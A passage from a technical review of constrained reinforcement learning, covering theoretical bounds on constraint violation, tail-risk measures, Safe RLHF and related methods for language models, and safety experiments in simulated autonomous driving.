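A positive λ holds steady only when J_c − d equals τλ, so the policy ends up slightly over the limit. With λ near 40, keeping this excess to 0.004 requires a τ of about 0.0001. At that value, p falls from almost 100% to almost zero within about 0.01 of λ = 40. For λ to settle in such a narrow range, the taxi's step size must be about 0.1 instead of 100, and λ then takes about 5,000 rounds to reach 40. This conflict between accuracy and speed helps explain why the convergence rates proved for regularised methods are so slow.

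### Bounds on hard violation

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) partly answered the question Efroni and colleagues had left open. They combined regularisation with optimistic estimates and proved that hard violation over K episodes grows no faster than K^0.93. This was the first such result for a primal-dual algorithm, but the bound is weak. Leaving out constants, K^0.93 is about 380,000 after a million episodes, while √K is 1,000. Halving the bound on the average excess per episode takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

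Any bound on hard violation also limits how many episodes can have a large excess. For example, if the total is at most 20, no more than 250 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.08 or more. When the total grows more slowly than K, the share of such episodes falls towards zero, whereas in the taxi's original cycle it stays at 20%.

Müller and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking the limit throughout the run, while the regularised version settled. As with the taxi, changing the step size altered the speed of the ordinary method's oscillations but not their size. The ordinary method looked better by the soft measures. They chose the settings for these tests by hand because the settings from their theorem would have needed many more episodes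 to show a benefit.

Later in 2024, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, lowered the bound to √K without any regularisation. They motivate the work with driving, where being overly safe in some episodes can't make up for crashes in earlier ones. Their multiplier has no memory of past violations. In each episode it is zero if an optimistic estimate puts the current policy within the limit, and otherwise it is

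(L + 1)/ρ

where L is the number of steps in an episode, with a reward of at most 1 per step, and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. At this price, no policy can gain by breaking the limit. For the taxi, which earns at most 10 per trip and has a ρ of 0.02, the corresponding price is 11/0.02 = 550, far above the 40 that makes the two policies tie.

If the taxi always jumped to the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier, it would alternate between hasty and cautious rounds under this rule, so the policy has to change gradually. Stradi and colleagues use a learning algorithm designed for rewards that change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, so it can handle sudden changes in the multiplier. The method requires the designer to know ρ.

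*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, an algorithm that combines regularisation with a shrinking safety margin. In earlier work with soft sums, the margins only needed to cover the total error. Suppose errors put the cost 0.03 over its target in one episode and 0.01 over in the next. A margin of 0.02 in both episodes makes the soft sum zero, but the first episode still exceeds the limit by 0.01. Margins of 0.03 and 0.01 add up to the same amount and prevent both violations. FlexDOME therefore shrinks its margin no faster than the errors shrink.

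The table compares the three primal-dual algorithms, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Hard regret adds up the shortfalls in reward relative to the best compliant policy, counting only the rounds with a shortfall.

| Algorithm | Hard violation | Hard regret | Guarantee for the last iterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | √K | no |
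| Zuo and colleagues (FlexDOME) | nearly constant | K^(5/6) | yes |

FlexDOME gives up reward for safety. Its bound on lost reward grows as K^(5/6), where K is the number of episodes. After a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, a hundred times √K. FlexDOME can also break the limit early in training, because a constant bound on total violation still allows violations in individual episodes.

### Guarantees for the final policy

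A bound on total hard violation can hold even if the last policy breaks the limit, because one more violation hardly changes the total. Developers who deploy the last iterate therefore need a theorem about that policy. Ding and colleagues add that a guarantee of eventual convergence is of little practical use without a rate, because convergence may be arbitrarily slow and the policy may oscillate widely in the meantime.

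They proved such rates for two methods that update the policy and λ together. One uses the regularised Lagrangian above. The other is unregularised and uses the last gradient to predict the next, which damps the oscillation. The second method's error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, but Lu and colleagues point out that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

Lu and colleagues start from *dual descent*, which solves the entropy-regularised problem almost completely for each λ before changing λ. This resembles Paternain and colleagues' approach in their grid experiment. It needs relatively few λ updates, but each requires an inner loop of policy training. Lu and colleagues then show that a single policy update per λ can be enough, at a slower rate. With n policy updates per λ and an accurate starting policy, the work grows like 1/ε to the power 2 + 3/2ⁿ. The exponent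 is 3.5 for n = 1 and 2.75 for n = 2, and it approaches 2 as n increases.

The next table gives some of the results they compare, for problems where the algorithm can calculate gradients exactly. The work is the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to bring both the loss of reward and the violation below ε. The figures for ε = 0.01 omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how steeply the work grows.

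| Method | Number of limits | Work | At ε = 0.01 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | one | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | every state is a possible starting state |
| Müller and colleagues | several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | episodes have a fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | several | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | an inner loop solves each problem accurately |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update per λ | several | 1/ε⁵ | 10¹⁰ | none beyond the usual ones |
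| The same with an accurate starting policy | several | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ | an inner loop solves the first problem accurately |

The condition on starting states is awkward for driving, because some episodes would have to begin with the car at full speed a few metres from a wall. Lu and colleagues remove this condition, which is one of the main advances of their work.

The algorithm has more work to do when it must also learn the costs and transition probabilities from experience. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of episodes needed in this case from about 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶. With ε = 0.1, that is a drop from 10¹⁴ episodes to 10⁶, again ignoring constants.

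A last iterate within ε of the limit may still be slightly over it. Ding and colleagues note that tightening the limit during training removes this excess. Tightening works better here than when the taxi's policy cycles, because the policy no longer swings. With the entropy term and a training limit of 0.01, the taxi would settle at 10% hasty trips and stay within the real limit of 0.02.

### Every policy within the limit

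A stronger guarantee covers every policy used during training, including the one used in the first episode, before the algorithm has any data. Müller and colleagues observe that such a guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, because an algorithm that knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities can't tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the designer supplies a policy whose expected cost, c₀, is known to be strictly below d. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of costs, adding the margin of error to each cost estimate. It runs the supplied policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. It then uses linear programming to choose the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic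 cost is at most d.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used in the K episodes then meets the limit, and regret still grows only as √K. The regret bound is proportional to 1/(d − c₀), so learning may be slow if the supplied policy only just meets the limit.

For the taxi, the supplied policy would be the cautious one, with c₀ = 0. If each trip is a single decision and the taxi will make a million trips with δ = 0.05, the formulas of Liu and colleagues have it drive cautiously for about 811,000 trips before the pessimistic estimate falls below 0.01. It still has no data on hasty driving, so the formulas give hasty driving a pessimistic cost of about 9, even though the true cost of a trip can't exceed 1. The taxi can therefore drive hastily on only about one trip in 900 at first. After 100 hasty trips, the share can rise to about 1%. A policy of driving hastily on every trip never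 passes the test, so the cycle never starts.

These numbers come from very conservative formulas, and a sharper statistical test would need far fewer trips. *DOPE* (2021) describes a similar algorithm that runs a safe baseline policy for a number of episodes calculated in advance. The algorithm then switches to policies that meet the limit under pessimistic cost estimates, while using optimistic estimates of the reward and transition probabilities.

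Without a known safe policy, Liu and colleagues can bound only the soft violation. But certifying a safe policy by testing may take the enormous amount of driving that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated for rare collisions. A parked taxi has a known constraint cost of zero, but it earns nothing and provides no data about driving. The algorithm would have to mix in a small share of untested driving. The theorem allows this because the limit applies to an average, but the first untested trip could still end in a crash.

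### Bounds for limits on every step

The results above concern the total cost of an episode. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) instead set a threshold for the mean cost of each decision. They add up the amounts above the threshold across every step of every episode, so a step below the threshold can't offset one above it.

They define an action as safe if its mean cost is within the threshold and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. Their algorithm, SVAE, begins with every action as a candidate. It removes an action when even the lowest plausible estimate of its cost is above the threshold, or when the action has led to a state with no candidates left. States with no safe action resemble the infeasible states of Ma and colleagues.

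For S states, A actions and H steps, the total excess grows no faster than H√(SAK), plus a term that hardly grows with K. If every action over the threshold exceeds it by at least a fixed amount, the total grows only as a power of log K. SVAE doesn't need a known safe policy, but it exceeds the threshold while learning which actions are unsafe.

With a threshold of 0.02 for each trip, the taxi would have to distinguish a mean cost of 0.1 from one of 0.02. This takes on the order of 1/0.08² (about 160) hasty trips, times a logarithmic factor. The taxi would then permanently stop driving hastily and earn 6 per trip instead of 6.8. But the threshold still applies to the expected cost, so it would permit an action with a 2% probability of a near miss.

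### From these theorems to deep networks

None of these theorems covers PPO-Lagrangian with a deep neural network. Most assume that the algorithm can keep a separate estimate for every state and action, and their bounds grow with the number of states. For the linear-programming methods of Efroni and colleagues, the bound on hard violation is about

H² √(S³AK)

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a problem with 100 states, three actions and 20 steps exceeds the highest possible violation until about 1.2 billion episodes. The methods may do much better than this worst case, but a car with cameras faces far more than 100 states.

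Some theorems give guarantees that depend on the number of *features*, which are numerical descriptions that similar states can share, instead of the number of states. Tran and colleagues prove last-iterate guarantees for policies whose preferences between actions are weighted sums of fixed features. Their proof also requires a critic that is optimistic for every state and action but estimates the policy's overall reward and cost accurately. They construct such critics for some structured problems, but a critic trained in the usual way for PPO-Lagrangian is not guaranteed to meet these requirements.

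Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, let the algorithm learn the features as well. Learning them requires some random actions, so the paper distinguishes between the policies the algorithm recommends and those it runs. With the best settings for each, the bound on hard violation grows like √K for the recommended policies and K^(7/8) for the ones it runs. A robot can therefore collide during training even if every recommended policy is safe.

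The proof assumes that the true transition probabilities are among a finite set of candidate models and that the algorithm can find the candidate that best fits the data. For a Safety Gym task, Zhou and colleagues used an approximate version of the algorithm with neural networks, which the theorems don't cover. They state that their bounds do not guarantee safety in each episode.

Developers can still add an entropy term or a shrinking margin to a deep-learning method, but they then have to test whether the policy converges and keeps its cost within the limit.

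## Does an acceptable average hide serious failures?

Critics of limits on the average expect an acceptable average to hide serious failures. Experiments with simulated robots and language models partly support them, but stricter methods have not always removed the failures.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker argue that expected cost treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones. They use duration as a sign of severity, so eight unsafe steps in a row count as worse than eight separate ones. Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), describes behaviour during training. For each episode in a round, they calculate

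(longest unbroken run of unsafe steps) / (length of the episode)

and keep the highest value in the round. EMCC is the average of these values over many rounds. In a 50-step episode, a longest run of eight gives 0.16 and a longest run of three gives 0.06, even if the total cost is the same. In their experiments, they calculated EMCC separately for each third of training and averaged only the highest 10% of rounds.

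They compared five algorithms on three Safety Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small task they designed in which a point tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest of Circle2D's four levels, CPO and WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that limits CVaR, were each unsafe on 11% of training steps. But CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.20 in the last, while WCSAC's fell only from 0.56 to 0.50, a large difference that the average training cost hid. WCSAC still produced the safer final policy, despite its longer unsafe runs in training. Its average cost was 0.01, within the limit of 5, while CPO's was 8.28.

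Two Lagrangian methods also differed in EMCC on a circling task with the Point robot. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to an algorithm that reuses stored experience, was unsafe on 33% of training steps, compared with 17% for TRPO-Lagrangian. Yet in the last third, SAC-Lagrangian's EMCC was 0.21 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.58. This comparison is unfair to TRPO-Lagrangian because it collected 20 episodes per round and SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The longest run of unsafe steps in 20 episodes will usually exceed the longest in one. The same bias worked against CPO on Circle2D, so CPO's advantage there is more convincing.

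A low EMCC doesn't imply a safe policy either. On three Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the forbidden area, at an average cost of about 9. Nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 give an EMCC of only 0.18, and TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC late in training was between 0.18 and 0.22, the lowest of the five algorithms. Eckel and colleagues therefore read EMCC together with the average cost. A collision that lasts a single step would also hardly affect EMCC.

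### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy and compared the average cost with the average over the ten highest-cost episodes, which is CVaR over the worst 10%. The cost limit was 25 throughout. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three or four training runs.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | Worst 10% |
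|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Point, goals | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Point, goals | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Point, goals | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | Point, goals | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Point, pushing a box | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Ant, speed limit | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Walker, speed limit | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

Most of the navigation policies also exceeded the limit on average, so checking the average would have caught them. The average hid the problem in two cases, CPO on the goal task and SAC-Lagrangian on the pushing task. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the overall average. SAC-Lagrangian came close to this maximum, with its worst tenth contributing 7.6 of the average cost of 8, or about 95%.

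Neither policy was much use, since CPO earned about a tenth of the return of the best algorithms and SAC-Lagrangian earned nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens in the worst episodes of a navigation policy that does its task well and meets the average limit. Short training may explain why no such policy appeared. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, whereas Spoor and colleagues, who trained for 35 million, almost met the same limit on a goal task and still earned a good return. The earlier test by Ma and colleagues is better evidence, because their PPO-Lagrangian policy could reach goals and met its limit on average, yet exceeded it in almost half of its episodes.

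On the speed-limit tasks, by contrast, when SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average, it also met it in the worst tenth of episodes. It failed badly on the half-cheetah task, with an average cost of 308. That average described individual episodes poorly because, in 200 episodes from one policy, the costs formed a low cluster and a separate high one, with 85 episodes above 250.

Tetteh and Fleming also tried four kinds of stricter method on two navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. One added the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, and another used a learned feasibility function. The other two adjusted the multiplier according to the worst recent episodes, and one of these also had a critic that predicted the worst outcomes for each action. On the goal task, stronger penalties drove the return towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was still above about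 130. Each configuration was run only once, but the results are evidence against the assumption that changing the limit is enough to remove the worst episodes.

### Safe RLHF

Developers use the same Lagrangian method to train language models. The prompt is the starting state, the model is the policy, and the response is the episode. In ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime.

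In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) modelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators ranked responses once for each quality and labelled each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful responses should have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

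They wanted every response y to every prompt x to satisfy C(x, y) ≤ 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they settled for a limit on the average over prompts and responses:

maximise E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

They trained with PPO and a learned multiplier, and added a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The multiplier update was

λ ← λ × exp(αλ(J_c − d))

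where α is a step size. This keeps λ positive and changes it faster when it is large.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training data. The share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model became more helpful. After the first round, it did better than models trained with one of seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The new prompts probably account for some of the later improvement, so the final figure doesn't measure the effect of the constraint alone.

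Several later methods keep this structure. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

### Harmless responses that offset harmful ones

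*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) objects that very safe responses to some prompts can offset harmful responses to others, which it calls "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

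Negative costs make this problem worse than in Safety Gym. When costs can't fall below zero, an average limit of 25 allows at most a quarter of episodes to cost 100 or more. When costs can be negative, an average limit of 0 doesn't cap the share of harmful responses in this way, because one response at −99 can offset 99 harmful responses at 1. In one experiment, the starting model already met the limit on average, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

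Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost of each response with

max(0, C(x, y))

The two costs in the example become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 now breaks the limit of 0. Hard cumulative violation also ignores negative amounts, but for each round of training rather than each response. RePO splits every batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness only, and on the unsafe ones using the combined advantage (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ), where A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages. The penalty λ rises whenever any sampled response is unsafe, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

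The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two starting models. The fourth column reports judgments by the same cost model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4 judged responses to a largely different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
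| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | initial fine-tuning | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost far below zero, yet the cost model classified almost a quarter of its responses as unsafe. RePO's improvement on Llama may come partly from a lower average cost, but on Alpaca the two methods' averages were close and RePO still reduced the unsafe share from 9.4% to 3.9%. RePO also scored higher than Safe RLHF for helpfulness on both models. GPT-4's lower figures suggest that many harmful responses remained under either method.

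### Later tests on language models

Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the finished model meets its safety limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the model meets the limit with high probability. The guarantee still concerns the average, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of the original model. The method sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and adds up the improvements at each rank. In the plain version of this constraint, a large improvement at low ranks can still meet the target even if the worst responses get worse. Other versions give more weight to the most harmful responses, and one counts only the worst fraction, like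 CVaR.

On a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model classified 93% of responses as safe after Safe RLHF, 92% with the plain version and 97% with the CVaR version. The CVaR version had a worse average cost than Safe RLHF but a better tail, so a developer who compared averages would have picked Safe RLHF, whose worst responses were more harmful. The CVaR version was also less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to produce harmful responses, an independent judge preferred the CVaR version in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 24.9%, and called the rest ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

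*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gave each training example its own limit and its own multiplier. The model had to refuse every harmful prompt with high enough probability and every harmless prompt with low enough probability. Over the worst 5% of test examples, the average loss on these constraints was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when the limit applied to the average instead. The model also stayed closer to the original helpful model. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed examples and not from its own responses, so the result carries over to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

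When each example had its own limit, 96% of the model's responses on a separate safety test were harmless. With a limit on the average, 53% were harmless at one setting and 78% at another, and the 78% setting moved the model more than ten times as far from the original. Individual limits can be impossible to meet for unusual or conflicting examples, so Hounie and colleagues also tested a version that relaxes them but adds a penalty for doing so. With that version, 60% to 77% of responses were harmless, depending on the size of the penalty.

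### Sharper costs and lower limits

Supporters of average limits can reply that these failures come from a badly chosen cost or limit. RePO supports the point about cost, because the average of max(0, C) is still an average, and limiting it to zero requires every response to be safe. A designer who accepts some harmful responses can limit their share directly by giving each harmful response a cost of 1 and each safe one a cost of 0, as with collisions. The choice of cost can also penalize long unsafe runs more heavily. If successive unsafe steps have costs of 1, 2, 3 and so on, a run of eight has a total cost of 36, while eight separate steps have a total of 8. This requires the robot's state to include the length of the current run.

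A sharper cost helps only if the cost model can detect harm. On test data, the cost models in Safe RLHF's three rounds classified between 85% and 96% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. With RePO, a harmful response that the cost model misclassifies as safe receives no penalty. Clipping the cost at −3 instead of 0 would also penalise responses that the cost model scores as only narrowly safe, at some loss of helpfulness.

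Lowering the limit on average cost is simpler. Dai and colleagues lowered theirs from 0 to −3 after the first round. This still allows a harmful response, because costs of −10 and 4 average −3. When costs can't be negative, a low enough limit does guarantee a bound on the average cost of the worst episodes. For example, if the average over all episodes is at most 2.5, the average over the worst tenth is at most 25.

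The difficulty is finding a useful policy that meets such a limit. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, found that PPO-Lagrangian followed whatever limit it was given but earned less reward under tighter ones. When Tetteh and Fleming lowered the training limit from 25 to 10 or 5 on two speed-limit tasks, SAC-Lagrangian kept the worst tenth of episodes within 25 on both and still earned a substantial return. PPO-Lagrangian did so on the hopper task but not on the half-cheetah task. Each result comes from a single run.

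Lowering the limit on average cost seems to work when one change in behaviour, such as running more slowly, makes every episode safer. It works less well when the worst cases are harder than the rest, because the policy can lower its average by becoming even safer in the easy ones. When Hounie and colleagues trained a model to rank search results, tightening the average limit left the largest violations in place, whereas separate limits nearly removed them. Navigation among many obstacles may be similar, since layouts change every episode and some are harder than others. In one series of single runs, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 41 with one hazard and 177 with eight, while the return stayed near 27.

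## What driving experiments show

Traffic also varies between episodes, and unlike the obstacles in Safety Gym, other vehicles react to the car. A policy has to avoid collisions without waiting indefinitely for a perfect gap. SafeRL-Kit, a 2022 benchmark, was an early attempt to compare constrained methods on driving tasks. It included a Lagrangian method, a method that corrects unsafe actions, and Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC). The later studies described here each present a new method, and most compare it with similar baselines, always in a simulator.

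### Five studies in simulated traffic

Two studies from Tongji University concern junctions without traffic lights. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a Lagrange multiplier with a step that corrects risky actions before the car carries them out. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops the multiplier. It instead trains a policy to maximise average return over the worst quarter of outcomes, and adds a safety filter.

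*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan et al., 2025) used both a multiplier and a filter to train a car to join a busy motorway. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin et al., 2026) trained one policy with a multiplier for ordinary traffic and a second for emergencies, and a filter corrects the second policy's actions. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen et al., 2024) used two multipliers, one for the average cost of a whole drive and one for danger in the next few steps.

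The table gives results for the first four studies. Each entry in the last three columns shows the collision rate, then the success rate.

| Study | Simulator and task | What counts as cost | Limit | Training | No constraint | Lagrangian | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | Highway-Env, junction, average of three manoeuvres | predicted collisions | 0.05 | 10,000 episodes, 5 runs | 15.9%, 82.7% | 12.6%, 85.7% | 1.6%, 97.9% |
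| Li, Yu and colleagues | Highway-Env, junction, ordinary traffic | closeness to vehicles or road edge, collisions, leaving the road | 0.2 | 3 runs, length not stated | 21.1%, 75.4% | 12.4%, 74.5% | 4.5%, 92.3% |
| The same policies | Highway-Env, left turn in dense traffic | as above | 0.2 | as above | 35.3%, 61.3% | 23.1%, 67.8% | 7.9%, 86.3% |
| Li, Yuan and colleagues | Highway-Env, motorway merge, medium traffic | collisions, predicted risks, needless manoeuvres | between 0 and 0.1 | 500,000 steps, 5 runs | 0.8%, 97.5% | 0.5%, 97.3% | 0.5%, 99.5% |
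| Rong and colleagues | SUMO, busiest of three junctions | long-term cost plus a learned "fear" signal | not stated | 150 episodes, 3 rounds | not tested | not tested | 2.9%, 97.1% |

The definitions differ between rows. Leng and colleagues count leaving the road as a collision, and Li, Yu and colleagues also count breaches of traffic rules. In both junction studies from Tongji, the car ran out of time in the remaining episodes. In the merging study, a success also requires a total cost below 0.5.

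### From a cost signal to a collision rate

In the study by Leng and colleagues, many design choices affect how a cost limit translates into a collision rate. The simulated junction has two four-lane roads, and each episode starts with up to ten other vehicles travelling at 6 to 10 metres per second. The car has 25 seconds to turn left, go straight on or turn right. It earns 100 points for getting across and loses 50 for a collision. Smaller rewards encourage it to drive smoothly and stay near its intended path at about 9 metres per second.

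The cost can rise before any collision occurs. At each step, the program predicts where every vehicle will be over the next few moments, assuming that the others keep their present speed and rate of turn. It enlarges each vehicle's outline by 20% to 50% to allow for errors, and adds to the cost whenever the car's outline overlaps another, with a larger addition when the car is moving faster. It then divides the total by the number of surrounding vehicles, so the same overlap adds half as much with ten vehicles nearby as with five.

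Two critics learn to predict the discounted sum of these costs from a given state and action, and the algorithm uses the higher of the two predictions. The limit of 0.05 applies to this prediction, not to the average over episodes. During training, the policy maximises reward minus

λ max(0, Q_c − 0.05)

where Q_c is the predicted cost. As in RePO's treatment of language models, a very safe situation can't offset a dangerous one. The multiplier rises whenever some predictions exceed the limit, but this formula never gives it a reason to fall.

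If the policy still proposes an action with a predicted cost above 0.05, the program adjusts the acceleration and steering in small steps, in the direction that lowers the predicted cost most while staying close to the original action. It stops when the predicted cost is within the limit or after 50 steps, so the car sometimes carries out an action whose predicted cost is still too high. Any error in the critics' predictions also carries over into the correction.

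The last component is an attention network, which is unrelated to the constraints. It learns how much weight to give each nearby vehicle, and its output doesn't depend on the order in which the vehicles are listed. Leng and colleagues trained versions with and without the different components and tested each in 500 episodes per manoeuvre. The table gives the collision rates.

| Version | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn | Average |
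|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, ordinary network | 20.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 15.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, ordinary network | 17.4% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| Multiplier and correction, ordinary network | 13.2% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| No constraint, attention network | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplier, correction and attention network | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

(The published average in the first row is 15.2%, which doesn't match the figures for the three manoeuvres.)

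The full method had about an eighth as many collisions as SAC-Lagrangian, but most of that difference came from the attention network. Without a safety constraint, this network reduced collisions from 15.9% to 4.3%, presumably because better information about the traffic helps the car find better gaps. Adding the multiplier and correction together removed about three fifths of the remaining collisions, compared with about half when they were added to the ordinary network.

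Leng and colleagues did not test the attention network with a multiplier but no correction, so their results don't show how well a plain Lagrangian method would do with a good network. That comparison matters most for judging the multiplier. They also report collisions rather than costs for the finished policies, so it is unclear whether SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its cost limit, which would be a fault in the training, or met the limit with a cost function that failed to predict many collisions.

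With a fixed penalty for coming within half a metre of another vehicle, SAC collided in 13.7% of episodes, close to SAC-Lagrangian's 12.6%. Individual runs typically varied by about four percentage points, so this experiment shows no clear advantage for a learned multiplier. CPO did worst, with collisions in 25.9% of episodes.

### Filters on a motorway and at a junction

In the merging study, a learned policy chooses one of five manoeuvres twice a second: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. A filter predicts the result of each choice and replaces any choice that looks dangerous. For example, if moving left would hit another car, the filter makes the car slow down instead.

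Li, Yuan and colleagues set the cost limit using rules that combine the passenger's tolerance for risk with the density of the traffic. A tolerance of 45% in fairly light traffic gives a limit of 0.0595, and more cautious passengers or denser traffic give lower limits. On this task, policies trained with limits from 0.001 to 0.1 earned nearly the same reward, although the strictest limits slowed training. The best results came at 0.01.

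The multiplier alone reduced the average cost in medium traffic from 0.25 to 0.13, still above the highest limit the rules can set. The full method, which adds the filter, reduced it to 0.02. But the cost and the filter rely on similar predictions. Both treat a move into an occupied lane as dangerous, and both flag a move to the right after the car has merged. A filter that blocks these choices will lower the cost even if it prevents no collisions.

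The collision rates suggest that this is roughly what happened. Li, Yuan and colleagues tested each policy in 400 episodes at each of three traffic densities. Their rates correspond to about nine collisions in 1,200 episodes with no constraint, five with the multiplier alone and five with the full method. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between nine and five about 40% of the time. The filter may have made the driving more sensible, but the experiment is too small to show whether it reduced collisions.

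At the junction, where collisions were far more common, a filter had a clear effect. Li, Yu and colleagues used a control barrier function, which limits how fast the car may approach the edge of a safe region. The next table compares versions of their method with and without this filter, where a "failure" is a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

| Version | Failures, ordinary traffic | Successes | Failures, dense traffic | Successes |
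|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.1% | 89.4% | 15.5% | 83.3% |
| Fixed filter | 4.6% | 9.2% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| Adjustable filter | 4.5% | 92.3% | 7.9% | 86.3% |

With the fixed filter, the car ran out of time in more than 86% of episodes, an extreme case of the excess caution that filters are criticized for. The adjustable filter measures how uncertain the policy is, partly by how much five separately trained critics differ in their estimates of an action's worst outcomes. It relaxes its requirement in familiar situations, tightens it in unfamiliar ones, and tightens it faster in the most uncertain 2.5%. With this filter, the car completed most of its crossings. In ordinary traffic it had no more failures than with the fixed filter, but in dense traffic it had more than twice as many.

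Relaxing the filter also weakens its guarantee, since the car may go slightly outside the safe region. Even the fixed filter did not prevent every failure. It predicts other vehicles' movements by assuming constant velocity, which is a poor assumption at a junction.

### Limits on every state

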